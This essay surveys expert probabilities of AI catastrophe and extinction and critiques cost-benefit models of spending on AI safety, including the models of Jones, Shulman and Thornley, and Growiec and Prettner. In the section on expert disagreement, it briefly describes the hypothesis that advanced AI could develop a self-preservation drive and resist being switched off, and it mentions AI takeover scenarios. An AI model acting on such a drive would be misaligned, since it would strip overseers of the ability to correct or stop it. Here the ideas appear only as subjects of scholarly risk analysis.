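In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals, the largest poll of the field at the time. One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

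If a programme removed a fixed share of the risk, an analyst using the mean would value it more than three times as highly as one using the median. A minority of very worried researchers raises the mean a lot, but the median doesn't depend on how high their answers are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for a version of the question that covered only the next 100 years. Either researchers expect most of the danger within a century, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

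The wording also combines extinction with outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, but a VSL applies only to deaths. The answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

### Tournaments and expert panels

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought AI experts and other specialists together with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Participants made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

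Nobody can check these forecasts until 2100, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's answers, hoping that accurate predictions would show an understanding of the opposing arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the participants who did this best gave much lower probabilities of extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This is some reason to discount the highest forecasts, but people who are better at predicting others' beliefs about extinction may not be better at judging how likely it is.

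The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer estimates from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 1% and 10%.

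An analyst who needs a single figure must therefore decide how likely each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, first presented panellists' predictions of one another's answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. The institute corrected the text after readers objected.

Superforecasters sometimes give higher estimates of AI risk than experts do. In the 2026 survey, they gave a median 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. So the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters probably reflected disagreement about the most extreme outcomes more than about whether AI is dangerous.

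Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures for the near future in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, they gave a 21.5% probability that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions.

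Their definition of "catastrophic" explains much of the difference. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democracy. Treating $100 billion and a million deaths as equal implies a value of $100,000 per death, but at HHS's VSL of $14.1 million, $100 billion is equivalent to only about 7,100 deaths. A panellist could also give a high probability while thinking mainly of cybercrime, so multiplying the 21.5% by a death toll would not give a valid estimate of expected deaths.

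| Who answered | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Experts, 2026 panel, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
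| Experts, 2026 panel, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar | 2030 | 21.5% |

The last figure is an average and the others are medians. Saeri and colleagues also let experts choose which risks to rate, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it.

### Individual judgements

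Well-known researchers' estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from current and former AI company employees. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

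Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, since each has a different time limit or condition and they come from people journalists chose to quote. Selection also affects group estimates. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on such risks, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

### How the wording changes the answer

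Some researchers thought the 2023 survey took the danger for granted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

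AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends it in its *FAQ*. Half of the respondents also answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out before the end and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. This answers the concern about people who quit partway through, but not the concern about people who never began. About six in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited did not complete the survey.

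In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", without suggesting any particular danger. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), reports that only 3% of the 3,718 written answers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI; in the full table, "alignment and control" is at 4%.

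These results don't contradict the 5% median. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues measured what comes to mind first, whereas a cost-benefit analysis needs a probability. But their survey does show that the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what most researchers worry about. Its response rate was under 8%, so nonresponse is a problem for it too.

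Questions that mean the same thing can get different answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The answers differed on every prediction question, and the survey team averaged them. In a later survey by Grace's group, the median probability researchers gave for human extinction or disempowerment was 10% when the question specified people's failure to control AI as the cause, but 5% when it asked about AI in general, which should be at least as likely. Different people answered the two questions, which may account for some of the inconsistency.

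The biggest effect of how the question was asked appeared in a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the organisers listed rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for a "1 in X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. If an analyst treats these answers as personal risks of death and uses a $10 million value of a statistical life, eliminating the risk is worth $200,000 per person under the first estimate and 33 cents under the second. The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Experts with settled views would probably change their answers less, but nobody knows how much less.

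Kestin and Soares reused the 2023 extinction question at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, telling the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range after it. People who chose to attend a talk by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were hardly typical, and the added assumption probably raised their answers. It is more revealing that nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them.

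### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Such a drive might make a system hard to turn off, so the groups disagree about whether people can always do so partly because they disagree about whether AI will have its own goals.

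The least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that better explanations of such concepts would help. But people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their scepticism may have come first. Safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less about some standard machine-learning concepts.

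The sample was small, only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which suggests that many sceptics doubt the size of the danger without dismissing it.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. In a 2023 project, 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants disagreed strongly about the near-term risk from AI. Yet their median forecasts of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30% and 40%. For a ten-year programme, the near-term forecasts matter much more.

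### What safeguards would achieve

A large risk doesn't by itself justify a programme, because the programme might not reduce it. Forecasters take into account what they expect governments and companies to do, so a low forecast doesn't show that safeguards are unnecessary. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An expert who expects strict rules may give a low probability of catastrophe because of them.

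In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts for estimates with and without safeguards. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the average probability of catastrophic harm fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 21% to 12% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The first drop, of 9.5 percentage points, is 95 times the 0.1-point cut that Shulman and Thornley assume for their $400 billion catastrophe programme, although the harms in the Delphi study could be far smaller.

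These figures can't show that safeguards are worth their cost, because experts were told to assume that the measures were cost-effective. Each expert may also have imagined a different set of measures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which measures would work, and that larger risks may have fallen further simply because they started higher.

The most specific estimates concern biological weapons. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The higher estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the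 law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

In that scenario, the safeguards cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, which prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year at the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker by the same amount, from 0.15% to 1.0%, and equates this with 12,000 expected deaths or about $100 billion. Those figures imply an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and about $8.3 million per death. The same cut in probability could therefore be worth 14 times as much, depending on how deadly the epidemic is.

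This is much closer to what a cost-benefit analysis needs than a single probability of doom. But it still consists of opinions about hypothetical safeguards, and someone would have to estimate what those safeguards would cost. The same experts also underestimated the pace of AI. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

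Experiments can test parts of these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares predictions with the results of a randomised trial in which the research group Active Site measured how much access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results better than biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also thought that the chance would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. The trial measured AI's effect on laboratory skill, but how much that skill raises the chance of an outbreak remains a matter of judgement.

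### Asking insurers to price invented disasters

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the US government ask insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a programme in which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly "data call" for the programme. Officials describe one hypothetical attack in detail, and each insurer estimates what it would owe. All except small insurers have had to take part since 2017.

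In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the exact coordinates of the crash and assumptions about how quickly cloud services recover. An earlier scenario modelled an attack on nuclear power plants, with total losses of more than $240 billion. The terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. At the value of a statistical life used by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a version of the programme for AI with the same budget would pay for itself if it prevented one death every two years.

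The reasoning behind the proposal appears in Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An estimate based only on past events gives no weight to any disaster that has yet to happen. Writing detailed scenarios turns some unimagined disasters into imagined ones, and underwriters can then give each a probability and a loss:

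expected yearly loss = the sum, over all scenarios, of yearly probability × loss

Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write the scenarios to work separately from the people who price them. They argue that pricing would also calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give little weight to the least plausible scenarios.

Copying the terrorism exercise directly would not produce probabilities, because the Treasury asks insurers to assume that the attack has happened. The 2025 paper adds probabilities, but underwriters have no more past cases of AI catastrophe than anyone else. Vivid detail can also mislead people. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which one group of forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States, and another group estimated the probability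 of the break alone. The first group gave a higher probability, although the break alone had to be at least as likely.

Insured losses also leave out most of the value of a life. A 2024 scenario about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta let insurers count only medical expenses when they estimated workers' compensation losses. A similar scenario for AI would need to report deaths separately so that officials could apply a value of a statistical life (VSL). Insurers may also be less willing to help with an AI scenario. EconoFact reports that many lack the confidence to cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable data on them.

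The exercise would be most useful for disasters on the scale of a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, because insurers know the costs of buildings, interrupted business and medical care. Its scenarios might also show which precautions are missing. It would be of little use for extinction, since nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

### Comparing chatbots with catastrophe

The deaths linked to chatbots are known, but their cause is uncertain. Nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe will happen. Researchers have not measured how many deaths a safeguard prevents for either risk. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory responses about self-harm fell by 65%, but this describes its chatbot's behavior, not deaths prevented. The laboratory trial similarly describes only what AI users can do.

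A randomised trial among users could show within a year or two how well a chatbot safeguard works, whereas researchers can test only some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason to demand better evidence from chatbot companies soon. In the meantime, an agency that accepts expert judgement about catastrophe should also accept it about chatbots, for instance by asking clinicians how many deaths a safeguard would prevent.

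To break even at a $10 million VSL, the hypothetical $100 million chatbot safeguard would have to prevent about 5% of the teenage suicides within its reach, and Shulman and Thornley's programme would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points. The median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if AI progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow, so the programme would have to remove about 4% of the risk in the first case and about half in the second.

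Those shares rest on Shulman and Thornley's assumption that a catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of the population. If it killed a tenth, the programme would need to cut the risk by about 0.22 percentage points, which is 22% of the risk under rapid progress and nearly three times the whole risk under slow progress. The true shares would be lower, because the programme lasts a decade and also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

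## Cost-benefit models of spending against AI catastrophe

Three calculations combine expert probabilities with a value placed on life to judge spending against catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley test whether a $400 billion package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters is worth its cost. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates what share of national income a society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate how much of that risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. All of these researchers conclude that governments spend far too little. But nobody has measured how much risk a given sum removes. The first two calculations depend on a guess about it, and the third leaves it out.

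### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley take their starting probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of catastrophe over the next 100 years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these make about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five in nine people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next decade. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

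Shulman and Thornley get from a cut of 0.1 percentage points in that risk to their ratio of about 1.6 in five steps:

| Step | Calculation | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points | The 0.1 is a judgement; 5/9 follows from the definition of a global catastrophe |
| Expected American deaths avoided | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 | Measured population |
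| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion | Lowest VSL that the Department of Transportation used for 2021 |
| Value after a ten-year wait | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion | Official 7% discount rate |
| Benefit-cost ratio | $646 billion ÷ $400 billion | 1.6 | Cost partly from published budgets |

To make the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk plausible, they imagine a huge set of worlds that differ only in the things people are uncertain about today. They say the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This helps a reader picture the claim but adds no evidence for it. The reduction is about a twentieth of their estimate of the decade's risk.

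Several of their other assumptions make the package look less worthwhile. They put all the costs first and all the benefits last, count only American lives, and ignore any effect on disasters that would kill fewer than 5 billion people. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefits come to $517 billion even if only those people are counted.

Shulman and Thornley's more favourable case gives a benefit-cost ratio above 20. It assumes that the spending cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think is a better estimate than 0.1. With a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion. The larger cut in risk multiplies the ratio by five, the higher VSL by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5, so the input with the least evidence behind it raises the ratio most.

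Shulman and Thornley's QALY version starts from the 14.6 billion years of life that Americans have left in total. Multiplying these by 0.1%, 5/9 and $100,000, then discounting for ten years at 7%, gives $412 billion. At the older threshold of $50,000, the benefit would be $206 billion, about half the cost, though they believe many of the individual measures would still pass a cost-benefit test. They discount the ten-year wait but not the years of life that follow. If they discounted those years too, as the Department of Health and Human Services does when it values a year of life, the benefit would fall below $400 billion at either 3% or 7%.

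AI accounts for very little of the package:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, continued for a second five years | $176.4 billion |
| A US network to monitor water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
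| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

The total is rounded up to $400 billion. About 94% of the itemised cost is for pandemics and 3% is for AI, so the ratio of 1.6 is mainly a result about pandemic preparedness. The pandemic measures can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting their yearly chance by a fifth would be worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

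Spending on AI has no such record. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. But they don't estimate how much of the 0.1-point reduction would come from the AI measures, so their calculation can't show whether those measures would pay for themselves.

### How Jones works out the best amount to spend

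Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats society as one typical person facing a single moment of danger about ten years from now. Until then the person divides an income, y, between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. Extinction then happens with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If it doesn't happen, the person enjoys the rest of a normal life, which has a value V. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

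u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u is the satisfaction, or utility, that the person gets from consumption, and β discounts the future. The best choice satisfies what economists call a first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how much one more dollar of safety spending raises the chance of having a future, which is only slightly, multiplied by the value of that future. If the right side is larger, the person should move money from consumption to safety until the two sides are equal.

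Jones rearranges the condition to find s, the share of income that should go to safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. Jones uses a benchmark risk of 1%, well below the 5% median in the largest survey of AI researchers. The value of life is a $10 million VSL divided by average consumption of $56,000, or about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%. Effectiveness is a guess, and only the value of life rests on measurement, though the VSL is disputed.

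Jones's full model specifies how the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, no amount of spending can remove half of the 1% risk. Spending a year's national output (GDP) on safety removes half of the rest, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, so each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. With ten years to prepare, the best policy in this model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

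| Input changed | Lower value | Best share of GDP | Higher value | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending (baseline 1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (baseline 50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP (baseline 50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life (baseline $10 million) | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
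| Years until the danger arrives (baseline 10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. In the third row, the best share is lower than in the baseline both when money achieves less, because spending is hardly worthwhile, and when it achieves more, because society can buy most of the available safety cheaply. These results all ignore people not yet born. If Jones also counts one future generation the size of the present population, the best share rises to 29.5%.

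### Why the shortcut gives 40%

Jones also offers a simple formula that makes the result easier to follow:

share of GDP ≈ value of the removable risk − 1 ÷ (part removed by one year's GDP × number of years)

A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the value of a life to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying 120 by the removable risk of 0.5% gives 0.6. Subtracting the second term, 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) or 0.2, gives spending of 40% of GDP, two and a half times the 15.8% from the solved model.

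The formula is accurate only for small budgets. It understates how quickly the returns to spending fall. At 40% of GDP for ten years, the next dollar would achieve about a sixteenth of what the first did, but the formula treats it as achieving a third. Correcting this lowers the best share of GDP to spend from 40% to about 21%. The formula also assumes that a dollar of consumption is worth the same however much people have already given up. In the model, someone who has lost 40% of their consumption values the next dollar 2.8 times as highly as before. Accounting for this as well lowers the share to 15.8%. When the risk is only 0.5% and the budget is smaller, the two methods nearly agree, with the formula giving 10% and the corrected calculation 8.3%.

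### When the best amount is nothing

Society should spend nothing on safety if the first dollar spent on it is worth less than a dollar of consumption. Under Jones's exact formula, that first dollar is worth about $4.20 in the baseline. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the first dollar would be worth about 85 cents and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, or if the risk were below about 0.24%.

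These cases are within the range of expert opinion. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 and AI experts gave 3%. Spread evenly, these are about 0.05% and 0.4% a decade. At the lower rate, the best share of GDP to spend in Jones's baseline is zero, and at the higher rate it is about 5%.

To allow for this uncertainty, Jones solved the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time left from 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and exactly zero in 33%. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose and on treating every value within a range as equally likely, so they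 shouldn't be read as a 65% chance that spending at least 1% of GDP is right.

### A mismatch in the units

Jones's results are too large for the value of a statistical life (VSL) they assume. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year, or about 12% of average US GDP per person, which Jones gives as $85,000. Nobody should pay more than that to remove the whole risk. But in Jones's baseline, people pay 15.8% of GDP a year, or about $134,000 each over the decade, to remove only a third of the risk, which is worth about $33,000 at the same VSL.

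The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending in units of ten years' GDP but divides the value of a life by one year's consumption to get 180. Dividing by ten years' consumption would give 18. The baseline therefore has the same effect as using a VSL of about $100 million.

With both quantities in ten-year blocks, the first dollar spent on safety in the baseline yields about 42 cents of benefit, so the best budget is zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%. The best budget is 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Most of the 10 million random runs would also give a best budget of zero, because Jones capped the risk at 2%. The quick estimate of 1.8% becomes 1.8% of one year's consumption spread over the decade, or about $33 billion a year for the United States.

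Jones's August 2025 slides keep the same inputs and the 8% average. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still describes annual spending of at least 1% of GDP as justifiable in most of the scenarios. With the units corrected, that claim holds only if the risk is several per cent within a decade or spending is more effective than the baseline assumes.

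Spending may well be more effective than Jones's baseline assumes. In that baseline, a year of US GDP, about $28 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion lowers it by 0.1 points, nearly 30 times as much per dollar. They are judging a specific list of cheap measures, while Jones is imagining a budget large enough to reshape the economy, and the first billions should reduce risk more per dollar than the last trillions. Despite this difference, both studies recommend spending more.

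The slides also make the more modest claim that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. At a $10 million VSL, each $100 billion must prevent 10,000 expected American deaths to break even, equivalent to lowering the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. The spending would fall well short of that under Jones's baseline assumptions but would easily achieve it if it were as effective as Shulman and Thornley assume.

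### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones first argues for large budgets by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If that response was reasonable, a similar effort to reduce AI risk might be too.

The comparison is fairly sound for the pandemic itself. With GDP at $85,000 per person, 4% is $3,400. At a VSL of $10 million, spending that much is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points, which would prevent about 112,000 American deaths. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States even with the precautions, so the precautions may well have saved 112,000 lives. In 2020, Robert Hall, Jones and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have been willing to pay far more, 28% of GDP, to avoid a disease that killed 0.44%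 of the population.

The pandemic comparison holds up less well as a guide to AI. The 0.3% death rate is what remained after people took precautions, so comparing it with the 4% of output lost doesn't show how much that loss reduced deaths. Jones also accepts that the pandemic was fairly short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Spending 4% for a decade would cost $34,000 a person and would need to cut the risk of death by 0.34 percentage points to be worthwhile, ten times as much as for a single year. Much of the lost output also came from people staying at home for fear of catching the disease, which wouldn't protect them from an AI catastrophe.

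### Replies to Jones

*Existential AI risk*, by the economist Judith Chevalier (2025), is the strongest published reply. She accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest much more, but doubts that governments value protection from extinction at anything like a VSL. She uses asteroids as a test case because, like AI, a large asteroid could kill everyone, and any country that stopped one would protect the others too.

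The United States began to fund asteroid deflection seriously in 2015, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid strike that would devastate the United States at 2.4 in a million and guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years that is a cut of 1.2 in 100,000, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion:

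implied value of a life = $3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million people) ≈ $0.75 million

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's baseline. In a 2023 poll, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it, so voters' indifference doesn't explain the difference.

The estimate is rough, with errors in both directions. About two-fifths of the 2.4 in a million comes from smaller asteroids that might destroy one American city, and Chevalier counts these as if they killed the whole population. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. Counting the protection beyond the first ten years would lower it. Either way, the figure stays well below an official VSL.

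Jones asks what governments should do, and Chevalier's evidence covers only what they actually do. The low price they put on asteroid protection could just as well be a mistake. Chevalier suggests two explanations for it: people may think extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or they may want protection but be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely event. The second fits the poll better, and it would apply even more strongly to an AI catastrophe, because nobody can calculate its probability.

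She also objects that the typical person in Jones's model gets the full benefit of their own spending, while a country that pays for AI safety protects everyone. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States does, and other countries spend almost nothing. The problem could be worse with AI, because if the United States slowed its own companies down, other countries would have more to gain by racing ahead, which could cancel part of the reduction in risk. A government deciding alone should therefore expect less benefit from each dollar than a model of one typical person implies.

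Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops. Jones holds AI progress fixed and varies only the safety budget, so his analysis counts only the money spent on a rule that delays a model's release. If safety measures slow down useful technology, the true cost is higher than the safety spending, x.

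Lashkari also asks whether climate change is a useful parallel, though its trends are easier to predict and its catastrophes more concrete. He puts US spending on climate prevention at 0.6–1.2%, presumably of GDP, far below Jones's 15.8%. Another of his suggestions would increase the safety budget. People often dislike not knowing a probability, beyond disliking the risk itself, and a government that shared this dislike might plan for the highest probability it considered plausible. Because expert estimates vary so widely, that rule could justify almost any budget.

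### How much risk to accept for growth

Growiec and Prettner start from a choice that Jones leaves out, which is whether to build the technology at all. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and compares two futures. In one, people keep control and consumption grows by 1.75% a year, close to the historical rate. In the other, AI takes over the economy and consumption grows by 30% a year for ever, unless the AI's goals conflict with human survival, in which case everyone dies immediately. The planner is indifferent when:

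(1 − probability of extinction) × welfare with AI = welfare without AI

In the baseline, costs and benefits are equal at a probability of 0.28% (one passage of the paper misprints it as 0.0028%). Above that, the planner would prefer not to have the technology. This limit is lower than the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and far lower than the AI experts'. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept the technology only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover.

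The limit is so low because extra consumption quickly loses its value in this model. Growiec and Prettner represent how quickly with a parameter, θ, which they set at 1.5 in the baseline. At that value, satisfaction has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can pass. If people today are already close to the ceiling, even unlimited wealth can add almost nothing to their satisfaction, while extinction would remove all of it.

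| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Estimates of θ from studies of individual behavior span this whole range, though more are above 1 than below it. Growiec and Prettner warn that a value estimated from personal choices may not describe how humanity should treat a risk to everyone.

A less visible assumption, the level of consumption at which life is only just worth living, matters about as much. The model needs this level because the planner gives death a value of zero. The paper describes it as a subsistence threshold, but the results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much, which fits average consumption of $47,000 and a threshold of $1 a year. Somebody with these preferences would pay about $20 million for one extra year of life, while wage studies suggest $600,000 to $800,000.

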